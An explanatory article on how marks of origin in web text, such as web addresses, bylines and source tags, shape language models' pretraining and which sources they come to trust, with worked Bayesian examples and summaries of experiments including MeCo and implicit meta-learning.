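# How marks of origin in web text shape what language models treat as reliable

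## Source, content and the tests that tell them apart

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a passage. ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the web, where a page has an address and usually a publisher's name, a byline, a copyright notice or a list of references. These marks of origin appear alongside the page's claims, so a model learns to predict both together. When it later treats one statement as more reliable than another, it may be responding to what the statement says, where it seems to come from, or both.

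*Pretraining* is the first stage of training, a large run on general text. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the word that came next in each passage becomes a little more probable. This rewards good prediction, and it rewards truth only where true statements are easier to predict. *Fine-tuning* is later training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions paired with the kind of answer the developer wants.

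A system with retrieval searches the web or a document collection when a user asks a question, and gives the model what it finds along with the question. Unlike training, retrieval does not change the model's parameters. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) note in *Whose Facts Win?* that the retrieved documents may contradict one another because one is out of date, two people share a name, or a document is false. Marks of origin can therefore affect a model both during training and when it reads documents to answer a question.

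### An invented page

A *provenance artifact* is a trace in a text of where the text came from, whether genuine or copied. *Content evidence* is anything in the text itself that bears on whether it is true, such as supporting facts, consistency, and numbers that add up. Here is a line-by-line analysis of an invented page about a new sleeping tablet.

| On the page | What it is |
|---|---|
| An address on the website of the "Northvale Institute of Public Health" | Provenance artifact (web address) |
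| "By P. Odell, Senior Epidemiologist" | Provenance artifact (byline) |
| Headings "Background", "Methods" and "Findings", over clipped, impersonal prose | Provenance artifact (house style) |
| "The tablet reduces night waking." | The claim |
| "We gave 200 adults the tablet and 200 a placebo." | Content evidence (supporting fact) |
| "Sleep improved for 120 people on the tablet and 60 on the placebo." | Content evidence for the claim |
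| A results table lower down: 62 improved on the tablet, 60 on the placebo | Content evidence against the claim (it contradicts the line above) |
| A reference with abbreviated journal title, volume and page range | Provenance artifact (reference format) |
| "Our editorial board reviews all bulletins." | Provenance artifact (boilerplate) |

Source and content are not always easy to separate. A placebo group makes a result more believable in itself, but careful publishers also tend to mention one, so the same line can influence a reader both through its content and as a sign of its source. To avoid this problem, experimenters change one artifact, or a plain statement of origin, and leave the rest of the text alone. The artifact or statement they change is called a *source cue*.

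### Why a source should count at all

It would be a mistake to treat every response to a source cue as a bias. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives sources a proper place. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (how likely the evidence is if the claim is true ÷ how likely it is if the claim is false)

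The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that the sleeping tablet works, and the institute is right 90% of the time, whether or not it works. The institute is then nine times as likely to announce that the tablet works when it does as when it doesn't. An announcement that it works therefore raises the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. The reader then sees that the results table contradicts the claim. If such a contradiction is 20 times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, the odds fall to 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45, a probability of 0.45 ÷ 1.45, or 31%.

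A model that ignores the contradiction stays at 90%, while one that ignores the institute falls from 50% to about 5%. Both are errors, because a sensible reader uses the source but lets a bad enough contradiction outweigh it. The question about language models is therefore how much weight they give to each.

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the contradiction would be equally strong evidence on the institute's page and on any other page. The figure of 9 applies only to pages from the institute, so it doesn't hold if the page came from someone else and carries a forged cue.

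There is a further wrinkle, which Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) work out in *Argument Content and Argument Source*. Most of the evidence on a page reaches the reader only through the source's own report of it. They therefore split the likelihood of a report into two cases:

P(report | claim true) = P(report | claim true, source reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | claim true, source unreliable) × P(unreliable)

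The strength of a report as evidence is the probability of receiving it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the source is reliable. A reliable source always reports correctly, and an unreliable one is right half the time. The probability of the report is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it is false, a ratio of 4 to 1. For a reader who starts at 50%, no report from this source can raise belief in the claim above 80%, however many experiments it describes. Hahn and colleagues call this a levelling out.

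The ceiling matters for the invented page because the page contains two kinds of evidence. Readers have only the institute's word that 400 adults took part in a trial, but they can see the contradiction between 120 and 62 themselves, even if they doubt the source. Internal contradictions and sums that don't add up are therefore a cleaner test of whether a model relies on content or only on the source's name.

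### Detecting a cue, using it, and letting it win

The claim that a model "relies on sources" may mean that it can detect a source cue, that the cue changes its answers, or that the cue overrides evidence in the content. Each of these needs its own experiment, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

An experimenter can test detection by asking the model directly. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote scenarios in which two sources disagree. Later checks had confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports, but only four of the other's eight. They ask the model which source has the better record, then ask in a separate request which version of events to accept. The second request leaves out the model's earlier reply, so that naming the better source cannot nudge the model into following it. This separation matters because some models name the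 better source almost every time but hardly rely on it when choosing which version to accept.

To test whether a source cue changes a model's answer, researchers keep the content fixed and change the source. Zhang and colleagues swap the two sources' track records, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how far the model's choices shift. If a model accepted the second source's version in 30% of scenarios when that source had the weaker record, and in 80% when it had the stronger, the effect would be 50 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues instead use a baseline without sources. They show the model two conflicting statements, record the probability it gives each answer, then add sources and record the change. Their statements concern fictional people, places and products, so the model can't rely on remembered facts. Both statements use the same table format to remove differences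 in style, and each pair appears in both orders because models tend to favour an answer for its position.

A large effect in either experiment is no sign of bad judgment. When two statements are equally plausible, the source is nearly all there is to go on, so relying on it doesn't override the content. The Bayesian reader above moved from 50% to 90% on that basis.

Testing for override requires content that points against the source and a standard for how much that content should count. On the invented page, the evidence taken together gives the claim a 31% chance of being true, so a workable standard is to count it as override if a model still rates the claim above 50%. A model that drops from 90% to 70% is harder to classify because it responded to the contradiction but gave it too little weight. Whether to call that override or underweighting is partly a matter of taste. Either way, the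 test needs a control version of the page with no source cue. If the model also misses the contradiction there, the problem is that it can't combine the evidence correctly, not that the institute's name swayed it.

### Crossing source with content

The usual way to test all of this in one experiment is a *factorial design*, which combines every version of the source with every version of the content. Two sources and two contents make four pages. The table gives the belief three idealised readers would hold after each page. It uses the ratios from the worked example, even starting odds and, for contrast, a second source that is right only half the time. For simplicity, it treats the absence of a contradiction as no evidence either way.

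| Page | Weighs both | Source only | Content only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source right 90% of the time, no contradiction | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Source right 90% of the time, contradiction | 31% | 90% | 5% |
| Source right 50% of the time, no contradiction | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Source right 50% of the time, contradiction | 5% | 50% | 5% |

The reader who weighs both source and content is indistinguishable from the source-only reader on the first page and from the content-only reader on the last. The second page separates all three, but running it alone isn't enough, because a real model could give an answer near 31% there for unrelated reasons, such as a general tendency to say "probably not". The other pages are needed to identify the cause.

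For the reader who weighs both source and content, the better source adds 40 percentage points when the page is consistent and about 26 when it contradicts itself. The better source multiplies the odds by nine in both cases, but the same multiplication changes a percentage less near 0 or 100. The result is an interaction in percentages, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Such an interaction need not mean that the reader cares less about sources when the content is bad.

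Hahn and colleagues ran the four-page version on people. In one scenario, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read a dialogue in which a speaker tells a listener that a drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. The number of experiments was one or fifty, and the speaker had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "excitingnews". The students rated, from 0 to 10, how convinced the listener should be. Ratings were higher for fifty experiments than for one and higher for *Science* than for the email, and the two together raised ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects. This fits the levelling out described above, since experiments reported in a spam email may never have happened, and reporting more of them therefore adds less.

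The source made a bigger difference than the number of experiments, but this is weak evidence about how people weigh sources in general, because *Science* and a spam email differ so much in credibility. If the choice had been between two decent newspapers, the number of experiments might well have made the bigger difference. Likewise, whether a model seems to be influenced more by source than by content depends on how much the experimenter varied each.

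Designs can include more factors. Zhang and colleagues cross three, for eight conditions in total: the source's track record, the quality of its current evidence, and whether the reports trace back to separate observations or a single shared one. Their scenarios have no correct answer until a trusted check settles the matter, so the design works well for measuring what influences a model but can't by itself show that the model is influenced too much.

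### How people weigh sources

Psychologists ran these experiments on people long before language models existed. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles under different names. They attributed an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy in an earlier questionnaire, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had. Across four topics, trusted sources produced a net shift of opinion towards the article in 23.0% of cases, compared with 6.6% for distrusted ones. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84.0% and 81.5% of quiz questions correctly. Distrusting the source therefore made them less likely to accept the content but had little effect on how much of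 it they learned.

Four weeks later the gap had closed, as agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Hovland and Weiss attributed this to readers no longer connecting the argument with its source. The main analysis included only 61 students. Because the strength of the articles never varied, the study shows that the source changed opinions, but not whether a trusted source could make a weak argument persuasive.

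Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, varied both the source and the arguments. Their 145 students at the University of Missouri heard strong or weak arguments for a compulsory final exam, attributed to either a high-school class or a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor. Half were told the exam might start the next year, and half that it was ten years off. For students who might have to sit the exam, persuasion depended on the quality of the arguments, and strong arguments worked about as well from the high-school class as from the commission. For the rest, only the source made a significant difference. People, at least, do not seem to give sources a fixed weight, and testing a model on one kind of question may not reveal much about how it treats sources on another.

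*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes vigilance towards the source, which means deciding whom to believe by judging whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, from vigilance towards the content, which means deciding what to believe. Some content, such as a logical proof, can be accepted without trusting the speaker, and some, such as a flat contradiction, can't be made believable even by a trusted one. The paper surveys research and proposes a theory, and doesn't rest on a single decisive experiment. A later statement of the view, *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), claims that people are largely immune to mass persuasion. That is hard to reconcile with the results for the Missouri students who had nothing at stake, though an opinion about an exam ten years away is a weak test of the claim.

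Sperber and colleagues also point out that the content of a message is evidence about its source, which the sleeping tablet calculation leaves out. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, whom you trust, tells you he is 22. Hardly anyone qualifies that young, so you have to become less confident either that Gil is a doctor or that Lucy is reliable. Similarly, a reader who catches the Northvale Institute contradicting itself has reason to doubt its claim about the tablet, and also to start its next bulletin at odds below 9 to 1.

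## Web addresses and other marks of origin in training text

Software usually removes the web address when it converts a page like the Northvale Institute's to plain text for training a language model. The model can then learn only from the marks of origin that remain. Some developers have put the address back, and their experiments show fairly directly how a model uses it.

### From crawl to plain text

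Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. Builders of public datasets tend to use Common Crawl, an open archive of such pages. Each page is stored as HTML, the code behind a web page, which contains the article along with menus, adverts and footers.

*Extraction* turns this code into text and tries to keep only the main content. Most of it is still done by programs with hand-written rules. Tools that use a language model take 36 to 237 times as long per page, according to *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark of extraction software. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three rule-based programs used to build well-known datasets. The first, jusText, splits a page into blocks and classifies each by its length, its share of link text and how many common words like "the" it contains. Trafilatura tries to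 keep more of the page, including lists, tables and comments. Resiliparse applies simple, fast rules to the HTML tags. Some older datasets, such as C4 and Dolma, instead used Common Crawl's own plain-text version, which retains more boilerplate.

The rules suggest what happens to each mark of origin:

| On the page | Usual fate in extraction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Leaves the text, though datasets often store it in a separate field | It belongs to the crawl record |
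| Menu, footer, copyright line | Mostly dropped | Short, full of links, outside the article |
| Byline | Depends on the program | A short line near the title |
| Dateline, such as "GENEVA, 4 March" | Survives | Part of the article's first sentence |
| Identifier within a sentence, such as a trial registration number | Survives | The programs drop blocks, not single words |
| Reference list | Depends on the program | Many links and few common words, but some programs keep lists |
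| Table of results | jusText generally drops it; the other two keep it, sometimes damaged | jusText favours full sentences |
| House style | Survives | It is in the sentences themselves |

Li and colleagues checked the treatment of tables on sample pages. The other rows are inferences from the rules, and individual pages will differ.

If the invented page has "Our editorial board reviews all bulletins" among its paragraphs, jusText will probably keep that sentence as ordinary prose. It will probably also drop the results table. A model trained on the output would then be trained on the institute's endorsement of itself without the numbers that contradict its claim.

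Losses like this affect what models can do. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture in which a fifth of the text came from pages with data tables. On a test of questions about tables, the model trained on resiliparse's output scored 11.9, compared with 3.7 for trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText.

### Duplicates and rule-based filters

Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of pages. A news agency's story may run on dozens of newspaper sites, and the choice of which copy to keep can be arbitrary. If a developer later attaches the stored address to the text, that address may belong to a newspaper that only reprinted the story.

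Other filters drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. They act on the extractor's output, so the choice of extractor also affects which pages get through. Li and colleagues ran the same filtering and deduplication on the output of all three extractors, and only 39% of the surviving pages got through with more than one. The choice also changes which publishers a model learns from. For about 27% of the sites with at least 50 surviving pages, one extractor accounted for 60% or more of those pages.

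The filters also seem to discard a lot of usable text. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied three widely used sets of rules to 18 million pages containing 17.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the rules left between 5 and 7 billion. In a check of 5,000 pages, a language model rated 31% to 65% of the dropped pages as worth keeping, depending on the rules used, though this is only one model's judgment.

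Yu and colleagues instead use a small language model for both extraction and cleaning. It can delete lines, discard a page or, when a page is informative but badly written, rewrite it. Rewriting can obscure a page's provenance by removing even the publisher's house style, leaving the publisher's facts in the small model's prose.

### What quality filters prefer

Many pipelines then apply a *quality filter*, a classifier that scores each page and keeps those with high scores. Developers train the classifier on examples of good text, which they have often chosen by source. For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from popular Reddit posts as the good examples, and random pages from Common Crawl as the contrast. The filter therefore measured how closely a page's wording resembled that of the favoured sources.

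In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter from its published description. Their version distinguished the two groups with 91.7% accuracy, using only words and short word sequences. They ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by about 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by about 5. Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher, though each of these effects was modest.

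This preference matters more because the preferred register doesn't seem to be a good guide to accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues used the filter to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085). The samples were large enough that, by the usual formula for the test they used, a gap of roughly two percentage points between the distributions would have been significant. The result shows that text can sound like Wikipedia or the BBC without coming from a reliable source. Because the ratings cover whole outlets, it doesn't show how the filter treats true and false articles from the same outlet.

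The filter did no better at assessing student writing. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, its scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (r = 0.12). The essay question predicted the filter's scores far better than the marks did.

Newer filters use different criteria. The one for FineWeb-Edu, a large public dataset, selects pages for educational value. As Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond URLs*, a language model graded 410,000 pages from 0 to 5, a simple statistical model learned to imitate the grades, and only pages that scored at least 3 were kept. Educational value is closer to what a reader wants than resemblance to popular links, but a clear, well-organised page can score highly and still be wrong. Some developers also still judge pages by origin. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of good tables, which they took from addresses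 they considered high quality, such as English Wikipedia and US government sites.

In the last step, mixing, developers combine collections in chosen proportions and sometimes repeat the smaller ones. Mixing determines how often each provenance artifact appears, but doesn't remove any. If the quality filter favours a house style and the developer repeats the collection containing it four times, the model will train on many examples of that style.

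### Predicting text with the address attached

A model trained on plain text still has an incentive to work out where a passage came from, because different sources continue the same words differently. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a training set drawn from only two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. The model's prediction is then a weighted average:

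p(next word | text so far) = p(next word | text so far, Wikipedia) × p(Wikipedia | text so far) + p(next word | text so far, Reddit) × p(Reddit | text so far)

Suppose a sentence begins "The tablet", and the next word is "reduces" 30% of the time on Wikipedia and 2% of the time on Reddit. If the model assigns equal probability to the two sources, it should give "reduces" a probability of 16%. If earlier sentences were chatty enough to make Reddit 90% likely, the probability falls to 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%. The model can therefore infer the likely source from style, even when the text contains no web address.

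In *metadata conditioning*, developers supply the source directly by placing information about a document, such as its web address, before the text during pretraining. The model then learns p(text | address) instead of p(text). In the example, a Wikipedia address raises the probability of "reduces" from 16% to 30%, no matter how chatty the passage sounds. Knowing the source never makes an ideal predictor worse on average. Its average gain equals the information the source carries about the next word beyond what the earlier text already provides. The gain should therefore be largest at the start of a document and shrink as the text reveals its origin.

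In most of these experiments, the address serves only as context, and the model is penalized only for errors in predicting the document itself. Developers have also used the method outside experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the paper on an open model of the same name, describes pretraining with each document's content type, language, domain and source placed before the text. The model first learned to predict these labels along with the text, but later training no longer penalized it for errors on the labels.

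### A marker for facts worth storing

Marks of origin may help a model use its memory better, as well as predict text better. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the effect on memory with invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A program had generated these facts at random, so the researchers could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored per parameter. When the training data contained only useful biographies and each fact appeared 100 times, models stored at least about 1 bit per parameter at their best.

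The researchers then diluted the training text so that useful biographies made up one eighth of the tokens. The rest were "junk" biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million others, so each junk fact appeared only rarely. In some runs, the researchers put a special token with no meaning of its own at the start of every useful biography.

| Training text | Times each useful fact appears | Useful knowledge stored per parameter, against training without junk |
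|---|---|---|
| Seven eighths junk | 100 | About 1/20 |
| Seven eighths junk | 300 | About 1/3 |
| Seven eighths junk | 1,000 | About 1/1.3 |
| Seven eighths junk, useful text marked | 100 | About 1/2 |
| Seven eighths junk, useful text marked | 300 | Equal |
| Seven eighths repetitive text about 1,000 people | 100 | Equal |

*The comparison in every row is with training in which each fact appears 100 times and there is no junk.*

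The marker reduced a twentyfold loss to a twofold one, although the model was never told what it meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. They conclude that a model given site names would identify on its own which sites are rich in knowledge and learn more from them.

The comparison with Wikipedia is limited because the junk biographies are no less true than the useful ones. The same kind of program wrote both, and they look alike. But useful facts recur and junk facts mostly don't, so storing a useful fact improves many later predictions. The last row of the table is consistent with this explanation, since text that repeats a few facts endlessly takes up little memory and does no harm. The marker seems to help the model select what to store, and a false claim repeated on thousands of pages under one address could benefit just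 as much.

The experiment was also simpler than the real web. It used no real addresses, and one marker coincided perfectly with useful text, whereas a real site mixes text worth remembering with trivial text.

### Real addresses and faster training

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained language models on documents labelled with real web addresses. Their method, MeCo, has two stages. For the first 90% of training, the site name, such as en.wikipedia.org, comes before each document. For the last 10%, the model trains on plain text so that it also works without an address. This second stage is necessary. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when tested without them, compared with 55.7% for a model trained the ordinary way.

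With both stages, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% after 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so MeCo used a third less data. Oddly, the MeCo model was no better at predicting plain text. Its test results were also uneven, with a gain of 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and a loss of 1.6 on a test of social reasoning.

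Of the ten tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring whether addresses help a model tell truth from falsehood, because it asks questions that many people answer with popular misconceptions. Training with addresses raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary training on either more text or more strictly filtered text raised it to 37.8%. The improvement is therefore little evidence that addresses taught the model which sources to believe.

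Gao and colleagues also varied what they put before the text:

| Placed before each document | Average on ten tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7% |
| Site name, such as en.wikipedia.org | 56.7% |
| Full address of the page | 56.8% |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2% |
| A random string, the same for every page of a site | 56.7% |
| A short topic label written by another model | 56.6% |

Random strings worked just as well as real addresses, without containing the word "Wikipedia" or any other site's name. Models must therefore gain from knowing which documents belong together, and a name's reputation or meaning adds no measurable benefit. Topic labels, which group documents by subject instead of origin, did almost as well. Rare sites also matter. The most common 0.2% of addresses account for about 42% of the text in this dataset, but naming only those sites and labelling the rest "unknown"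 brought a smaller gain.

These differences are small, and each comes from a single training run. Gao and colleagues argue that their runs vary little. Li and colleagues trained models of similar size three times each, scored them on a different group of tests, and found standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0 points. A one-point gain from one run would be weak evidence by itself, but it is more convincing because MeCo also helped at four model sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and on three datasets. The finer rankings in the table are less certain.

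Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) ran an independent test, reported in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, with mixed results. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, putting the full address before a random 90% of the text throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, the model matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without addresses. The benefit appeared only when each test question followed five worked examples. In that setting, the model trained with addresses scored 47.8% at the end of training, against 46.7% for the model trained without them. Without examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. They found no gain from MeCo's two-stage recipe, perhaps because the data, models and testing software differed.

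In the same experiments, labelling documents with a quality score or a broad topic didn't speed up training, which suggested that addresses were special. The follow-up that November, *Beyond URLs*, revised that conclusion. The original quality scores were whole numbers, and FineWeb-Edu had already removed everything below 3, so only three levels remained. When Fan and colleagues kept the first decimal place, quality scores sped up training as much as addresses did, again reaching with 60 billion tokens what otherwise took 100 billion. Detailed topic labels saved 20 billion tokens. Averaged over three runs, the final scores were 47.7% for addresses and 47.3% for each kind of detailed label. Labels apparently help when they are fine enough to separate documents that really differ, as addresses are.

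An address can also hint at a page's content. The follow-up tested the parts of the address separately. The opening "https://" gave no benefit on the tests, the site name raised the average to 47.2%, and the rest of the address, which often summarises the page, raised it to 46.9%, but neither part did as well as the full address. Fan and colleagues think that prediction gets easier partly because the model can copy from the address, since one ending in "/wiki/Metadata" contains a word that the page is about to use. Any experiment with full addresses therefore mixes information about the source with hints about the content.

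### When the address does harm

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) offer a likely explanation for the need for worked examples in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They studied conditioning in an artificial language, where they could control everything. Grammatical rules generated each sequence of symbols in five steps. At each step one of two sets of rules applied, which made 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. Metadata labels identified the rules used at the first step, the first three steps or all five. Half the training sequences carried these labels, and the other half carried blanks.

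After training, the models received the start of an unlabeled sequence and had to complete it grammatically. The table gives the share of correct completions.

| Labels in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| First step | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| First three steps | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five steps | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

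Models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely when given an opening of five symbols. They matched the comparison models when given longer openings, and some did slightly better.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same kind of sum as in the Wikipedia and Reddit example. To continue a text x without a label, a model needs two abilities:

p(continuation | x) = Σ p(continuation | x, label) × p(label | x)

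The first term is the ability to continue a text of a known kind, and the second is the ability to recognise the kind. Labels make the first easier to learn, but they give the model less practice at the second because they often identify the kind already. The benefit of labels therefore appears when a text's opening is long enough to make its kind easy to recognise, while after a short opening the model has to guess. Direct measurements support this account. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the labels from the models' internal activations. For models trained with three or five labels, the classifiers did no better than chance after five symbols, but most of the gap had closed by 50 or 100.

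Five worked examples lengthen a prompt in this way, so the account fits the results on FineWeb-Edu. The harm may be smaller in English, because even a short question reveals its subject and register, whereas a five-symbol opening in an artificial language contains very little information. MeCo's final stage of training on plain text may also restore some practice at recognition, though the grammar study didn't test that recipe.

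The trade-off suggests that a web address does more than add knowledge about sources. A model trained with addresses can become worse at recognising the same kind of text when the address is missing.

### Choosing an address, and what that shows about belief

Once a model has learned p(text | address), a user can choose the address. When Gao and colleagues put www.factmonster.com, a trivia site, before questions from a test of everyday knowledge, their model answered 60.9% correctly, compared with 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with boards.4chan.org, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Made-up addresses can also help. The researchers invented one for each of their ten tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, and the model's average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. With the same addresses, an ordinary model's average rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%.

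Starting from en.wikipedia.org instead of an empty prompt also made the MeCo model several times less likely to produce toxic text. It reduced toxicity in the ordinary model too, but by less. The ordinary model presumably learned something about what follows "wikipedia.org" from the many addresses in links and citations in its training text.

The address changed which kind of page the model was continuing, and forum posts contain more wrong answers and jokes than trivia pages do. The parameters were identical in both runs, so the model still had whatever it needed to answer the extra 7% of questions when the forum's address came first. The higher score with the trivia site's address doesn't require the model to trust that site more, much as writing a convincing horoscope doesn't require believing in astrology.

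Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on news articles with the web address, country and continent in front. They then asked the models questions whose answers depend on place, such as which agency publishes the census. Each question came with two countries and a correct answer for each, so the truth wasn't in dispute. They measured how often the model's preference moved to the right answer for each country.

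Most of the effect came from naming the country in the prompt. At 3 billion parameters, when the prompt named the place, a model trained without these labels switched correctly on 21.4% of question pairs, and one trained with them did so on 24.1%. Training with the labels added 2.8 points, up from 1.7 at 1 billion parameters. In a separate comparison of how well models predicted news text, the web address alone gave nearly all the benefit, because it often reveals the country. In the question pairs, both answers are equally reliable, and the model uses origin to work out where each one applies.

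The experiments show that models can learn a great deal about sources from a web address at the top of a page. They can use the address to predict wording, to sort documents into groups and, if the biographies are a fair guide, to select which facts to store. But a model could do all of this while treating every source as equally reliable. To show that a model trusts some sources more than others, an experiment would have to teach it one claim under a reliable site's name and another under an unreliable one's, then find that it relies more on the first when no site is named. The claims would have to be new to the model, and the experimenter would have to control how accurate each source is.

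## How training teaches a model to believe one source over another

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) directly tested whether training can teach a model to trust one source over another. The two sources were random strings, so pretraining could not have favoured either.

### Two tags and an alias

The researchers started with 4,000 famous people and six questions about each, on topics such as occupation, nationality and date of birth. They replaced every name with a random alias, so a question might read "What did xyz do?" Separate one-line texts, which they called definitions, linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with one of two tags, random six-character strings that stood in for sources. One tag appeared only on correct definitions and the other only on incorrect ones.

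They then fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model. The table follows a few aliases through the experiment, with invented tags.

| Step | Reliable tag, "fkqzpw" | Unreliable tag, "mvotrd" |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, definition | fkqzpw xyz Cleopatra | mvotrd abc Socrates |
| First stage, question and answer | What did xyz do? Queen | What was the nationality of abc? United Kingdom |
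| Second stage, definition only | fkqzpw bgn Darwin | mvotrd qwe Curie |
| Test, no tag | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |
| Answer if the model absorbed the definition | Scientist | Scientist |

The definition of the alias xyz and the questions about it are separate training texts, so the model never sees them side by side. But if the model learns that xyz refers to Cleopatra, it can use what it already knows about her to predict the answer "Queen". Learning that abc refers to Socrates makes its predictions worse, because the answers about abc describe someone else. The second stage introduces new aliases for new people, with definitions but no questions. A model that treated every definition as true would answer "Scientist" for both bgn and qwe.

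The model answered more accurately about aliases that the reliable tag had introduced. The gap was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, each with fresh tags and aliases, and it was wider on direct questions about the person's name. The model had still learned to predict the wording of both sets of definitions equally well. Similarly, Hovland and Weiss's students learned from sources they distrusted.

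Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect *implicit meta-learning*. Ordinary training has made the model absorb later statements more or less strongly depending on their source cue. "Meta-learning" means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because no part of the training algorithm is designed to produce it. The second stage contains no questions, so treating the tags differently doesn't benefit the model there.

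The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name, the model did better with this unknown tag than with the reliable one, which doesn't fit the other results well. The researchers say they are unsure why, and when they mixed both stages into a single run, the reliable tag came out ahead. On that one test, at least, the first stage seems to have taught the model to discount a bad source but not to prefer a good source to an unknown one. This difference matters for the web because most sites are unknown to the model.

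### What changes the size of the effect

Most real sources are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. When the researchers made the tags less reliable, the gap between them shrank, and at 50% reliability the tags made no difference.

At 95%, a few first-stage aliases had false definitions with the mostly reliable tag, and a few had true definitions with the mostly unreliable tag. The model absorbed the false definitions with the good tag more than the true definitions with the bad one, even though five question-and-answer pairs contradicted each false definition. This could mean that the source outweighed the content, but the model may instead have repeated the false definitions because the test required a name and no other text gave those aliases one.

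The effect depended heavily on word order, which was normally tag, alias, name. On requests for the name, it appeared only if the name came last. This partly reflects a known weakness of language models, which often fail to learn "B is A" from "A is B". When the tag came last, after the alias and the name, the effect vanished on those requests and was weaker on the ordinary questions. That makes sense because the model predicts text from left to right, so a tag at the end comes too late to affect how it predicts the claim. If the same holds for web pages, a dateline at the top should influence learning more than a copyright line at the bottom.

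Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Larger models also know more about Socrates and Curie, and the definitions help a model answer the questions only if it has that knowledge, so the trend is weak evidence that larger models judge sources better.

The effect also appeared in Meta's Llama 2 and in an image-recognition network. It appeared weakly in a small language model trained from scratch on number puzzles, so it doesn't depend on anything learned from web text.

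### Two proposed mechanisms

The first proposal, *gradient alignment*, concerns the training step itself. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is small when the model gives a text high probability. The gradient records how the loss on a text would change if each parameter moved slightly, and a training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. After one small step on a definition, the loss on a related question changes by roughly this much:

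change in the question's loss ≈ −(step size) × (definition's gradient · question's gradient)

The dot denotes a dot product, which is large and positive when two large gradients point the same way. When they do, a training step on "fkqzpw bgn Darwin" also makes "Scientist" a more probable answer about bgn. The hypothesis is that the first stage changes the parameters so that the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag are better aligned with those of their questions.

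Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this in models that had finished the first stage but not started the second, and found that the gradients were indeed better aligned for the reliable tag. They also varied the batch size, the number of examples averaged before each step. In theory, small batches push a model towards aligned gradients. The effect weakened as batches grew and practically disappeared when each step used the whole dataset. But accuracy fell on everything else too, so the models trained with large batches may simply have learned less.

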